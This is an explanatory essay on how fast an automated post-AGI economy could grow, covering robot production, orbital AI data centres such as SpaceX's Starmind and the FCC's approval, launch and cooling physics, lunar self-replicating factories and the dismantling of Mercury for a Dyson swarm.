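The reply works if the remaining tasks are ones most people can learn, such as clearing jams or fitting cables. It works less well if they require the few thousand specialists who keep chip-making machines running, because laid-off drivers and accountants could not learn that job in a few months. It also doesn't cover tasks that resist automation for decades. Some jobs, such as babysitting and singing, can stay human without slowing growth, because they aren't needed to make more machines.

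All of this concerns what would happen after full automation. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is an interview with Binder for Forethought's podcast. Vasco Grilo, who reposted it on a discussion forum, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion to be possible but "say very little about its likelihood". Binder more or less agrees. He writes that today's AI is not close to AGI and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed. His calculation is strong evidence that machines could reproduce quickly if labour were free, but it does not establish when, or whether, labour will be free.

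### Metals, chips and permits

One reader of Forethought's note objected that robot factories would still need raw materials, whose prices would soar as soon as demand did. Davidson and Hadshar thought this unlikely to stop growth. They argued that shortages had never capped GDP growth, because people had always used less, found substitutes or mined better. Another reader answered that a shortage of land had capped growth for most of history.

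Binder's detailed figures mostly support Davidson and Hadshar for the first few doublings. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even large cost increases do little harm, and iron and aluminium are abundant. Copper would be harder to supply. The average ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% now. If the economy grew tenfold, miners would be digging ore with about 0.15% copper. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper sits inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Long before that, manufacturers could switch much of their wiring to aluminium, which is bulkier but lighter.

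Computer chips are a bigger gap in the analysis. Input-output tables record how many dollars each industry spends, so a unique lens and a box of screws count as the same kind of thing if both belong to one category. A part that only one firm in the world can make would not show up. In replies to readers, Binder says he is sceptical of a chip bottleneck because chips are a small share of the capital needed, but he has not looked into it in detail and might have missed one hidden inside a larger industry. He also accepts that growth could suffer badly if AI workers needed a thousand times more computing power than he assumes, though he doubts that would last.

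Some bottlenecks are local. A country can import robots, but it also needs land, foundations and power lines at home, and permission to build them. If every new building took two years to come into use instead of none, Binder's emergency rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.49, so slow permits would delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it.

A ban could prevent this growth, at least where it applied. Binder thinks bans would fail because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and would be enormously profitable, so some government would always allow one. This argument is more convincing for the later stages than for the start. A country with few chip plants or machine-tool makers would first have to import the equipment, which gives the countries that make it some control. That control would weaken as the new industry made more of its own parts.

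### Robots in 2026

Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for more than fifty years, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance. Machines have long done skilled physical work when a person supplies the judgement. Surgeons operate through them, and technicians have used them to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. Binder takes this as evidence that control, not hardware, has held robots back.

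AI is now supplying some of that control. Developers record people operating robots by remote control and train models on the recordings. According to Binder, the resulting systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, and large language models can direct robot arms, drones and robot dogs. These are real advances, but Binder gives no failure rates, and anyone running a warehouse or a steelworks would need to know how often a machine fails over months of work.

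Few of the general-purpose machines exist. In May 2025 Forethought put the number of humanoid robots ever produced at under 100,000. Binder's model of the transition passes 20 million robots in about the fourth year after full automation. Growing from 100,000 to 20 million takes between seven and eight doublings. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. At that rate the growth would take nearly half a century, and at one doubling a year it would take less than eight years. Binder's model reaches 20 million sooner because existing industry would switch to making robots. As a check, *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites a 2025 study by the research group Epoch AI, which thought that factories could plausibly be making 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand suddenly surged.

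Prices have already fallen for small models. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid, the G1, for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly hopes to get its full-sized Optimus down to $20,000. But *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the current cost of humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, because manufacturers build them in small numbers with much custom engineering. The $30,000 price in Binder's model is a forecast for mass-produced robots.

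At that price, a robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. If it did only a tenth as much work, it would take more than a year. Robots might also need human help. If each needs three minutes of help an hour, one worker can look after twenty, which is enough for the twentyfold growth in Binder's reply to the economists. If each needs half an hour, one worker can look after only two.

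## Data centres in orbit

An automated economy on Earth would compete for land, power lines and building permits. AI companies already do, and several now propose moving some of their computing to solar-powered satellites, which would require a very large number of cheap rocket launches. By December 2026, a few organisations had test satellites in orbit and SpaceX had conditional permission for up to a million satellites, but nobody had a working orbital data centre of commercial size.

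### SpaceX's plan

On 30 January 2026 SpaceX applied to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to a million satellites. Three days later its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that SpaceX was merging with his AI company, xAI. Astronomy's *Musk sets sights on data center megaconstellation, but is it possible?* (2026) puts the value of the merger at $1.25 trillion. SpaceX told the FCC that the satellites, now named Starmind, were a first step towards a "Kardashev II-level civilization", according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*. Such a civilisation can use its star's entire energy output, for example by building a complete Dyson swarm.

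SpaceX's web page *Starmind* describes the first design, AI1, as a satellite 70 metres across and 20 metres high when unfolded. Its computers would draw 120 kilowatts (kW) on average and 150 kW at peak. SpaceX claims 70 kW per ton, so each satellite would weigh about two tonnes. The company is building a factory in Bastrop, Texas, to make thousands of them. Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) reports that a million satellites would supply 120 gigawatts (GW) of computing, enough for tens of millions of advanced AI chips and perhaps 100 million.

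SpaceX has given the public and investors different dates for deploying its orbital data centres. On its web page, it promises deployment "as soon as late 2027", and Wall (2026), in *Green light for Starmind*, reports that the company aims to launch the first satellite in the third quarter of 2027. In its filing for a stock market listing in May, it told investors to expect the first deployments "as early as 2028".

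SpaceX has also been more cautious about cost when writing to investors than Musk has been. Musk said in January that space would be the cheapest place for AI "within two years, maybe three at the latest" (Goldman, 2026, *Elon Musk is pushing to build data centers in space*). But The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) quotes a filing in which SpaceX warned that its plans relied on "unproven technologies" and "may not achieve commercial viability". The warning shows that the company does not guarantee Musk's date, but it does not show that SpaceX privately expects to fail, because US law requires companies to list such risks and listing them protects a company from lawsuits.

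### What the FCC approved

The FCC partly approved the application on 25 November 2026. *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and all one million by 2040. It loses the authorisation if it misses a deadline. The first deadline is easy to meet, since SpaceX has seven years to launch one satellite.

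The approval is narrower than many headlines suggested. The satellites would communicate mainly by laser, and TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation* explains that the FCC authorised specific radio links for backup and emergencies. The FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for limiting debris only for orbits below 600 km. SpaceX wants to operate satellites up to about 1,000 km, and must file a final debris plan before it launches anything into the higher orbits. The FCC did not find that orbital data centres would work or make money.

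Amazon's satellite business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had asked the FCC to refuse approval. Amazon called the plan a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan", according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026).

### Google, Blue Origin and others

Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025 and planned to launch two prototypes with the satellite company Planet by early 2027. *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit* (Beals, 2026) announced the launch of an earlier test satellite on a shared SpaceX flight on 1 October. Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space* reports that the satellite carries four of Google's AI chips and has solar panels rated at about 1 kW, and that the team made contact and found it working normally. Two more satellites are due in 2027 to test laser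 links. Google calls the project research and does not describe the prototype as a data centre.

In November 2026 Google also signed a launch deal with Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company (Bonk, 2026, *Google signs deal with Blue Origin to send satellite data centers*). Each satellite would have about the capacity of one data centre rack, according to Slashdot's *Google Signs Deal With Blue Origin to Send Satellite Data Centers* (2026).

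In March 2026 Blue Origin asked the FCC for permission to launch up to 51,600 satellites for its own plan, Project Sunrise. A few weeks earlier, Amazon, which Bezos also founded, had urged the regulator to reject SpaceX's application as "speculative, and unrealistic". Broadband Breakfast's *Blue Origin Submits Satellite Application for Space-Based Data Centers* (2026) reports that Blue Origin asked to be excused from the usual deployment deadlines. Its application gave no computing capacity or timetable, according to dpa-AFX's *Blue Origin Seeks Approval Satellite Orbital Data Center Network* (2026). Blue Origin was still waiting for a decision when the FCC approved SpaceX's plan, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026).

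In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud became the first to put a powerful AI chip in orbit, launching a fridge-sized satellite with one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used in data centres on Earth. Astronomy reports that the satellite trained a small language model and ran Google's Gemma model. In May 2025 China had launched the first 12 of a planned 2,800 satellites for its Three-Body Computing Constellation. Even the full network would have far less computing power than a large AI data centre on the ground. The state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation has also announced plans for gigawatt-scale infrastructure in space.

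### One satellite, step by step

**Sunlight to power.** Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts per square metre. If panels turn 25% of it into electricity and always face the Sun, 120 kW needs

120,000 / (1,361 × 0.25) ≈ 353 square metres

That would fit easily within AI1's dimensions. But the estimate assumes new panels and leaves no power for pumps, lasers or steering. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* gives the solar array's peak power as 250 kW, which would need about 735 square metres. The difference may be a safety margin, or it may reflect a newer design, since the FCC (2026) noted that SpaceX plans several versions of the hardware.

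Generating a gigawatt would take about three square kilometres of solar panels at 25% efficiency, because each square kilometre receives only 1.36 GW of sunlight. One engineer told Goldman it would take about one square kilometre, which is too low.

Satellites in the right near-polar orbit can follow the line between day and night and stay in sunlight almost all the time. SpaceX also plans to use orbits tilted 30 degrees to the equator. At 600 km, a satellite there can spend about 35 minutes of each 97-minute orbit in the Earth's shadow. It would need about 70 kilowatt-hours of battery storage and nearly 60% more panel area to keep running at 120 kW throughout the orbit, or its chips would have to stop while it was in shadow.

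If a million satellites could run 100 million chips, each satellite would carry about 100 chips. At 1.2 kW per chip, including supporting equipment, each would need about 120 kW, so about 8,300 satellites would use as much power as a one-gigawatt data centre.

**Heat to radiators.** Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip comes out as heat, and in a vacuum it can leave only as infrared radiation. For a flat radiator that emits from both sides, the area needed is

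A = P / (2εσT⁴)

Here P is the heat in watts, ε is the emissivity (how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect emitter), σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and T is the absolute temperature. With an emissivity of 0.9 and a temperature of 330 K (57 °C), a radiator needs about 99 square metres to shed 120 kW. At 300 K it would have to be almost 50% larger.

The radiator also absorbs some heat. If it stays edge-on to the Sun, the main source is the Earth's infrared glow, which adds roughly 50 watts per square metre to each face and raises the required area to about 109 square metres. New Atlas gives AI1's radiator as 110 square metres, two-sided and edge-on to the Sun, so SpaceX's figures are consistent with the physics. At the 150 kW peak, the radiator would warm to about 73 °C. That leaves little margin, because the chips have to be hotter than the radiator for heat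 to flow out of them. If the same radiator had to shed all 250 kW from the solar array, it would reach about 118 °C, too hot for ordinary chips, so the satellite presumably can't use that much power for continuous computing.

SpaceX would divide the heat from a data centre of several hundred megawatts among thousands of satellites, each handling about twice the 70 kW that the International Space Station's main radiators remove. Critics often point out that the data centre would need thousands of times the station's cooling capacity, which is a fair comparison for the total but not for each satellite. The difficulty of cooling therefore depends mostly on weight, cost and whether pumps and pipes survive for years without repair.

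AI1 would send its results by laser to SpaceX's Starlink satellites, which already provide internet access. A chatbot's answers are small files, and light crosses 1,000 km in about three milliseconds, so distance alone would not prevent a chatbot from running in orbit. Training a large model is harder because tens of thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly. With 100 chips per satellite, training on 100,000 chips would require 1,000 satellites. Google proposes flying 81 satellites within a one-kilometre radius and linking them by laser, but nobody has yet tested such a cluster. The first large orbital data centres would therefore be much better suited to running finished models than to training new ones.

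### Ten thousand flights a year

*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) quotes Musk's claim that launching a million tons of satellites a year, at 100 kW per ton, would add 100 GW of computing annually. Starship, the rocket SpaceX is developing for the job, should carry about 100 tonnes, so a million tonnes would take 10,000 flights a year, or 27 a day. At AI1's advertised 70 kW per ton, adding 100 GW a year would take about 39 flights a day.

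SpaceX launched roughly 2,200 tonnes in 2025, using its smaller Falcon rockets. Starship is still in testing, and Wall reports that it released 26 Starlink satellites on each of its two most recent flights. To make launches cheap, SpaceX has to recover and reuse both stages. The Los Angeles Times describes the launch tower catching a returning upper stage a day after that flight's booster exploded. This is progress towards full reuse, but SpaceX is still very far from a flight every 53 minutes.

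The FCC's deadlines are nearly as demanding. If SpaceX launched the last 500,000 satellites evenly between November 2038 and November 2040, it would have to launch 684 a day, enough to fill about 14 Starships. According to Libnanews' *SpaceX* (2026), operators worldwide launched just over 4,000 new payloads in 2025, or 11 a day.

Satellites also wear out, and Wall gives the next generation of Starlink a working life of about five years. If Starmind satellites last as long, a full constellation would lose 200,000 a year, and replacing them would take about 11 Starship flights a day just to keep the constellation the same size. A company that launched 100 GW every year would stop growing at about 500 GW, when its annual losses equalled its launches. Musk's longer-term answer is to build satellites on the Moon.

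### The cost dispute

Sunlight in orbit is free, so the cost of launching a satellite partly replaces the electricity bill of a data centre on Earth. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a data centre running continuously spends about $700 a year on electricity for each kilowatt it uses. The table shows launch costs spread over five years for two satellite weights. The lighter weight is SpaceX's claim for AI1, and the heavier one is from an independent study, *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026).

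| Launch price | 14 kg per kW (SpaceX) | 40 kg per kW (Turyshev) |
|---|---|---|
| $200 per kg | $570 a year | $1,600 a year |
| $1,500 per kg | $4,300 a year | $12,000 a year |
| $2,900 per kg | $8,300 a year | $23,200 a year |

The last two rows use the range that Free Press Journal gives for current prices, at which launch costs at least six times as much as the electricity it saves. At $200 per kilogram, launch would be competitive only for a satellite as light as SpaceX promises. Similarly, Google Research's *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* estimates that launch prices may fall below $200 by the mid-2030s if they keep falling with experience, and that launching and running a space data centre could then cost roughly as much as the energy for one on Earth. Google advocates the idea, yet its date is several years later than Musk's.

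The table leaves out the cost of building the satellites. Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, included it. He assumed that infrastructure on Earth costs $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. A satellite weighing 40 kg per kilowatt can match this only if it costs no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to build and launch. The launch price of a Falcon 9 alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times that. He concluded that general computing for people on Earth would be economical only if satellites lasted long, stayed busy, exchanged little data with the ground and cost very little to build and launch. He thought processing data collected by other satellites was a more promising early use.

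Much of the dispute is therefore about weight. If AI1 needs only 14 kg per kilowatt, Turyshev's allowance rises to between $700 and $2,800 per kilogram, a launch price Starship might reach. But AI1 would have to be extraordinarily light. Its radiator and the smallest possible solar array cover about 460 square metres. Even if the chips and everything else weighed nothing, those surfaces could average no more than about 4.6 kg per square metre. SpaceX has not yet flown an AI1, so the 14 kg figure is a target.

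Bill Ray, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, wrote that "the economics do not work", and Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, called the idea "just not economical". Garman's company rents out data centres on Earth, so he is not neutral, but he is right that launches are too expensive at today's prices.

Proponents reply that electricity on Earth is becoming hard to get at any price. SpaceX argues that orbit is the fastest way to expand when companies can't find enough power on the ground. Local opposition is growing too, and CBS News reports that US voters approved dozens of proposals to restrict data centres in the 2026 midterm elections. If AI is profitable enough, companies might pay extra to avoid years of waiting. This is the best argument for orbital data centres, and a calculation based on today's electricity prices doesn't account for it. However, companies could also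 put solar panels and batteries in a desert. A panel in constant sunlight in orbit collects about five times as much energy as one in a sunny desert, but it has to be launched there.

Jeff Thornburg, a former SpaceX engineer who led the development of Starship's engine, told Goldman that the physics was sound but that mass production would come after 2030. Blue Origin's chief executive, Dave Limp, has suggested a timeline of five to ten years, according to Antena 3's *Proiectul Sunrise*. Neither man opposes the idea, but their estimates don't support Musk's timetable.

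### Radiation, repairs and old chips

Earth's atmosphere and magnetic field shield computers on the ground from most space radiation. In orbit, radiation gradually damages chips and can also flip individual bits, which corrupts a calculation without damaging the chip. Google exposed its Trillium chips to a proton beam, with a total dose at least as high as they would receive in five years in orbit, and found no permanent failures from accumulated damage. The result is encouraging, but only one chip received the highest dose, and a proton beam doesn't reproduce launch vibration or years of heating and cooling. The October satellite should provide better evidence.

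On Earth, a technician can replace a broken chip. Musk says orbital data centres would have "no ongoing operational or maintenance needs", which in practice would mean leaving failed chips in place and letting capacity decline. If 5% of the remaining chips failed each year, 77% would still work after five years, and average capacity over a five-year life would be about 88%. At 10% a year, the average would fall to about 78%. These rates are illustrative, but they suggest that chip failures would make computing in orbit more expensive without making it impossible. A failed pump or power converter could be worse, because it might disable the whole satellite.

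A short life in orbit is less of a problem for the chips than for the equipment around them, because AI chips go out of date within a few years and many operators would want new ones anyway. A data centre on Earth can keep its building, cooling and power supply when it replaces its chips, but an orbital operator would also have to replace the panels, radiators and lasers, and launch everything again.

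### Crowding, re-entry and astronomy

Libnanews cites a European Space Agency figure of about 15,800 working satellites in orbit in mid-November 2026. A million would be more than 60 times as many. The number of pairs of satellites would rise roughly 4,000-fold, because it grows with the square of the number of satellites, although satellites on well-separated paths never meet. SpaceX says it would test each satellite at a low altitude before raising it. Its Starlink satellites already avoid collisions automatically, and Wall describes the company as extremely proficient at this.

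That system works only while a satellite can steer. If 1% of a million satellites failed before SpaceX could dispose of them, they would leave 10,000 uncontrolled objects, each tens of metres across. Below 600 km, the atmosphere usually drags a dead satellite down within years, but near 1,000 km it can stay up for centuries. SpaceX had asked to park some old satellites in distant orbits around the Earth or Sun. RBC-Ukraine's *SpaceX хоче вивести на орбіту мільйон супутників Starmind* reports that the FCC refused for lack of evidence that this would meet its rules, so SpaceX would need separate permission.

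If each satellite lasts five years, about 550 a day would burn up in the atmosphere, or roughly 400,000 tonnes a year, since most old satellites would be disposed of this way. Astronomy reports that re-entering satellites could release far more aluminium into the upper atmosphere than meteoroids do, with uncertain effects on the climate. SpaceX (2026) replied to objectors by promising to deploy the system in phases, monitor the atmosphere and adjust its plans if necessary. The promise is sensible, but no outside body has set a level of harm at which SpaceX would have to stop. The FCC declined to carry out a full environmental review, citing a policy adopted in October that US environmental law does not cover activity in space.

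Astronomers are unlikely to avoid the effects altogether. The American Astronomical Society warned that the satellites would be bright because of their size, and that those in higher orbits would stay visible for longer each night. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Plan for 1 Million Satellites Could Waste Taxpayer Dollars* (2026) reports that the society credits SpaceX with making Starlink less disruptive through design changes. The society wanted the FCC to require similar cooperation for Starmind, but the FCC relied on SpaceX's promise to coordinate with the US National Science Foundation. Design changes could reduce the sunlight that the satellites reflect, but they can't do much about the infrared glow, because each satellite has to radiate more than 100 kW of heat to keep its chips working.

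## Self-replicating industry on the Moon and around the Sun

Satellites built on Earth can multiply only as fast as rockets can launch them. Industry that copied itself using material already in space would avoid that limit. The best-known plan for doing this on the Moon still comes from NASA's 1980 summer study. A 2013 paper by two Oxford researchers applies the same idea to Mercury to build a Dyson swarm.

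### NASA's lunar factory

The NASA team designed a "seed" weighing 100 tons, which it compared very roughly to the payload of four Apollo missions. After landing, robots would put up a small solar array and radio beacons, level the ground and lay a floor. Unpacking would take a year. The finished seed would be a disc 120 metres across under a roof of solar cells, and it would use about 1.7 megawatts.

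| Unit | What it does | Mass (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Mining robots | Dig and haul soil, remove waste | 4.4 |
| Paving robots | Melt soil into basalt slabs with focused sunlight | 12 |
| Chemical plants | Extract elements from the soil | 15–76 |
| Fabrication plants | Cast parts and finish them with lasers | 0.1–20 |
| Assembly robots, warehouse and vehicles | Store parts and join them into machines | 2–3 |
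| Mobile robots | Install and repair machines | 4 |
| Computer and radio beacons | Direct the work and guide the robots | 3.2 |
| Solar roof | Supplies electricity | 22 |

The chemical plants would sort minerals with an electric field, then use hydrofluoric acid to separate out aluminium, iron, magnesium, titanium and silicon. Waste would go back into the pit around the factory, and the paving robots could then cover it so the factory could spread outwards.

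The seed was supposed to make 100 tons of its own components in a year. The team chose the mass and the time as reasonable trial values, then checked that they were consistent with estimates for each unit, which Freitas and Gilbreath describe as crude. A workshop from the same period, described in the Space Studies Institute's *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980), was more optimistic and expected a 37-ton lunar base to copy its launcher, chemical plant and machine shop in 90 days.

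NASA's team calculated that the factories could produce about a million tons a year after ten working years, assuming that all existing factories work together on each new one so that every copy starts work sooner. If each factory built its own copy instead, the same ten years would give only 512 factories and 51,200 tons a year. The team's growth table allows two calendar years for each working year, presumably because the factory stops during the lunar night. Supplying 1.7 megawatts through one night of about 14 days would take some 3,000 tons of batteries at 200 watt-hours per kilogram, or thirty times the mass of the seed. A nuclear reactor could avoid this, but the factory would then have to build reactors too.

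### The last few per cent

Earlier studies of space factories had found that 90 to 96% closure was possible for particular products. The remaining "vitamin parts", such as chips, ball bearings and precision instruments, would come from Earth. Freitas and Merkle stress that the 1980 team instead aimed for 100% closure in materials, parts and energy, though people on Earth might still direct the work.

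Rare elements make that difficult. The team measured the problem by the mass of soil a factory must process for each kilogram of product:

R = O / (E × I)

The soil needed per kilogram of product is R = O/(I × E), where O is an element's share of the product, I is its share of the soil, and E is the share that the plant manages to extract, assumed to be 93%. Lunar soil is 6.8% aluminium, so a machine that is 10% aluminium needs only 1.6 kg of soil per kilogram to supply that metal. But copper makes up just 14.4 parts per million of the soil, so if 1% of the machine were copper, R would be about 750. The seed's two mining robots could together dig only about 4,000 tons a year. Supplying the copper for 100 tons of machinery a year would take about 37 such robots, weighing about 80 tons in total.

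The team therefore designed the factory to need only 18 elements, which reduced R to 45. A factory that used all 84 elements common in American industry would have had an R of nearly 3,000 and might have taken 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself. In every case the team examined, 90% closure required an R of no more than 14, so most of the digging was needed for the final 10% of closure.

Even with 18 elements, the factory would have to recycle its chemicals carefully. Processing 45 kg of soil yields about 7 grams of fluorine, so if the factory lost more than that per kilogram of product, it would slowly run out of acid.

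Making every part is harder to plan than extracting every element, because each machine added to make a missing part has parts of its own, and some of those may need more machines. If every ten kinds of part require another five, the list of parts eventually stops growing at twice its original length. If they require nine, it grows tenfold, and if they require ten, it grows without end.

The list of this kind for chip-making is unusually long. Freitas and Merkle report that the NASA team allowed 7 tons and 20 kilowatts for a chip plant. Today, a single extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on advanced chips, weighs more than the whole 100-ton seed. A lunar factory could control its motors with much simpler chips, but the AI needed to run the factory without people would probably require advanced ones.

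Suppose a 100-ton factory makes 96% of its own mass, doubles every year, and can import 1,000 tons of parts a year. It grows exponentially for eight years, to about 25,600 tons. After that, the imports support only 25,000 tons of new machinery a year, so reaching a million tons takes another 39 years, compared with just over five if it had kept doubling. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) proposes phasing out the imports gradually. Operators on Earth would start with simple equipment and use it to make more capable equipment, landing as little as 12 tons over about 20 years. This would produce between 156 and 40,000 tons of industry, depending on the assumptions.

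### SpaceX's lunar satellites

Elon Musk's plan for the Moon starts with partial closure. On SpaceX's first earnings call as a public company, in August 2026, he said that robots would help build factories there to make AI satellites. *‘Pure insanity’* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company's filings describe mining lunar soil for aluminium, titanium and silicon, while chips and some other materials would come from Earth. An electromagnetic launcher called a mass driver would then throw the finished satellites into space.

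The stated plans differ greatly in scale. In February, Musk wrote that lunar factories could add 500 to 1,000 terawatts (TW) of AI satellites a year (quoted in David, *Elon Musk wants to put a satellite catapult on the moon*). SpaceX's IPO prospectus refers only to "terawatt-scale" annual growth (quoted in City AM, *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions*).

SpaceX claims 70 kilowatts per ton for its first satellite design. At that ratio, adding one terawatt a year would take about 14 million tons of satellites. At 1.2 kilowatts per chip, they would need about 830 million chips. If each chip weighed 100 grams with its packaging, the chips sent from Earth would weigh 83,000 tons, about 0.6% of the satellites' total mass. Importing chips could therefore work at this scale if factories on Earth could make that many.

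Launching the chips from Earth would not work for 500 TW. That would take about 7 billion tons of satellites a year, nearly four times the world's annual steel production, including about 42 million tons of chips. Musk hopes that SpaceX will eventually launch 10 million tons a year in total. Factories on the Moon would have to make the chips, or at least the heavy parts of their packaging.

Musk also said that adding 500 to 1,000 TW a year would "harness a non-trivial percentage of the sun's power". At a steady 1,000 TW a year, reaching 1% of the Sun's output would take 3.8 billion years. The claim makes sense only if the factories keep multiplying, which again raises the problem of closure.

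SpaceX has not shown how it would do any of this. *Elon Musk wants to launch AI satellites from the Moon* (Thubron) noted in February that Musk had given no engineering plan, cost or timetable for the launcher and factory. Musk has said that SpaceX could build a "self-growing city" on the Moon in less than ten years, according to The Space Review's *Musk's Moon mania*, but the investor warning reported by The Star covers lunar industry as well as orbital data centres. *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that in November SpaceX was set to compete for NASA contracts worth $10 billion to build a lunar base. A base for astronauts would provide useful experience with landing, power and dust, but a factory would require much more.

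### Launching without rockets

To leave the Moon for good, an object has to reach the escape speed of about 2.4 km/s (more precisely, 2.38). The minimum energy per kilogram is

½v² = ½ × (2,380 m/s)² ≈ 2.8 million joules

This is about 0.8 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an electric kettle uses in 20 minutes. Leaving the Earth takes 22 times as much, even without air resistance. At 70 watts per kilogram, a satellite would generate as much energy as its launch required in about 11 hours, so energy is a minor obstacle.

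The launcher has to deliver that energy very quickly, however. Its length depends on how much acceleration the cargo can survive:

length = v² / 2a

Thubron writes that satellites would have to withstand 10,000 g (ten thousand times Earth's gravity) or more, but that applies only to a track about 30 metres long. At 100 g the track would be 2.9 km long. A two-ton satellite would spend 2.4 seconds on it and need an average of 2.3 gigawatts, so the launcher would have to store energy between launches. Launching one terawatt of satellites a year would mean launching one every 4.4 seconds.

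Mass drivers exist only as prototypes on Earth. The physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed them for the Moon in 1974 and built early versions with Henry Kolm and student volunteers. David reports that later work suggested a launcher could be only 160 metres long. A launcher that short would accelerate its cargo at about 1,800 g, which lumps of ore could survive but a folded solar array probably could not.

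Robert Peterkin of General Atomics, a company that makes electromagnetic launchers, wants the US government to adapt the aircraft launcher on the carrier *Gerald R. Ford* for use on the Moon. The carrier's launcher shows that large electromagnetic launchers can work in regular service, but aircraft leave it at only about 70 metres a second. Escaping the Moon requires 34 times that speed and over 1,000 times as much energy per kilogram.

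### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) propose the most ambitious plan in *Eternity in six hours*. They studied how easily a civilisation could send self-copying probes to every reachable galaxy, because easy travel would make the absence of visible aliens more puzzling. The launches would take up to six hours of the Sun's entire output, so Armstrong and Sandberg worked out how to collect that energy.

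They chose Mercury because it is close to the Sun and about 70% metal. Half of its mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, would allow 3.9 kg per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. The collectors would be separate thin mirrors that focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells. The plan works as a loop:

1. Machines set up one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
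2. The panels power mining equipment and mass drivers, which throw material into space.
3. Factories turn half of that material into collectors and put them in orbit around the Sun, which takes five years.
4. The collectors beam power back to Mercury, where it launches more material.

Armstrong and Sandberg assume a fully automated process in which a third of the collected sunlight reaches Mercury as useful power and a tenth of that power goes into lifting material.

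Sunlight at Mercury's distance averages about 9,000 watts per square metre, so each square metre of collector supplies 3,000 watts, 300 of which go to lifting material. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 million joules. One square metre of collector can therefore lift about a ton in a year, enough for more than 130 square metres of new collectors.

The swarm grows quickly even though new collectors take five years to start work. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be fully dismantled in 31 years and 85 days. The last material would need up to five more years of processing, so the complete swarm would take about 36 years. Growing from one square kilometre to the full sphere takes about 55 doublings, or one every seven or eight months on average.

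Most of the material moves in the last four years because that period contains about six doublings, and each doubling moves as much as all the earlier ones together. After 27 years, Mercury would still have nearly all its mass.

*Eternity in six hours* says that the details hardly matter as long as the loop works. This is true of efficiency, since making each collector ten times less productive would lengthen the doubling time by only about 60%. The assumption that the loop works without people matters much more. The paper treats self-copying machines and AI as plausible "over the next few millennia", and its 31-year estimate starts when all the technology is ready. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* calls the paper's probe design a striking example of exploratory engineering, the method Drexler used for nanofactories. As with Drexler's designs, it remains an open question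 whether anyone could build it.

### Forty-seven doublings

Growing from 10⁹ kg (a million tonnes) to 10²³ kg, about a third of Mercury's mass, takes 47 doublings, because 2⁴⁷ is about 1.4 × 10¹⁴.

| Doubling time | Total time | Time for the last 99% of the mass |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 4 years | 7 months |
| Six months | 24 years | 3.5 years |
| One year | 47 years | 7 years |
| Two years | 94 years | 14 years |
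| Five years | 235 years | 35 years |

The starting mass makes much less difference. A 100-ton seed needs only about 13 doublings to grow 10,000-fold to a million tonnes, which adds just over a year if each doubling takes a month.

No one has evidence for a one-month doubling time in space. Estimates for automated factories on Earth are around a year, and those factories would have air, water and rich ores. NASA's lunar factory would need two calendar years per doubling if each factory built its own copy. The shorter times assume much better technology, possibly including nanotechnology.

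### Heat, materials and distance

Heat is a serious problem for the 31-year schedule. Lifting all of Mercury against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. Doing so evenly over the last four years would take 1.4 × 10²² watts. On the paper's assumptions, nine times as much power would go into refining and losses. If all that energy became heat on Mercury and radiated from its surface, the surface would reach about 13,000 K, more than twice as hot as the Sun's. Armstrong and Sandberg mention cooling the core as a concern but leave it out of their calculation.

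If all the refining stayed on Mercury and its surface could not exceed 1,000 K, disassembling the planet would take more than 100,000 years. Engineers could move the refining into space, where radiators have more room. But if the mass drivers wasted even a tenth as much energy as they put into the material, fast disassembly would still heat Mercury to about 4,300 K, hot enough to boil iron. The departing material could carry that heat away by leaving several hundred degrees hotter. So fast disassembly may be possible in principle, but only with very efficient launchers and almost no refining on the ground.

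A shortage of rare materials rules out some designs. If Mercury contained the same share of silver as lunar soil, collectors that used one milligram of silver per square metre would need nearly three times as much as the planet holds. Present-day solar panels use a gram or more per square metre. Iron mirrors and heat engines avoid this problem, but each collector still needs electronics to steer and communicate.

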